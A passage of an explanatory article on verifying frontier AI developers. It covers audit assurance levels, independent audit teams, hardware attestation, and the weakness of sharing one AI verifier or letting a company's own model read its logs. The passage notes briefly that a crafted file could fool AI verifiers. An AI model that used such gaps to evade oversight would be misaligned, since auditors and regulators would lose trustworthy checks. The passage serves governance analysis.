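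- hardware attestation, with laboratories taking sample chips apart to look for tampering;
- several independently selected audit teams that share no dependencies;
- short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff;
- rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power;
- experts who try to defeat the verification system itself.

The rule about shared dependencies would exclude METR's arrangement, in which the inspected company supplied the model that read its logs. The rule should probably also stop several audit teams from using the same AI verifier, because a file that fooled one copy would likely fool the rest. The rewards and inspections address completeness, which the other measures can't ensure if a site is undeclared.

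According to the paper's summary, AAL-4 auditors could rule out materially significant deception, but its detailed description says that no system of verification gives absolute guarantees. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote in January 2026, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. That looks very optimistic, given the weaknesses of current trusted hardware and the early state of network taps. It is also sooner than the five years or so that Harack and Trager estimated elsewhere for checks on data centres. Both are listed as authors on the auditing paper, though it notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

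For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If the leading companies all reached AAL-2, their auditors would be much better at finding negligence and selective reporting, but they could still miss a training run that a company chose to hide.
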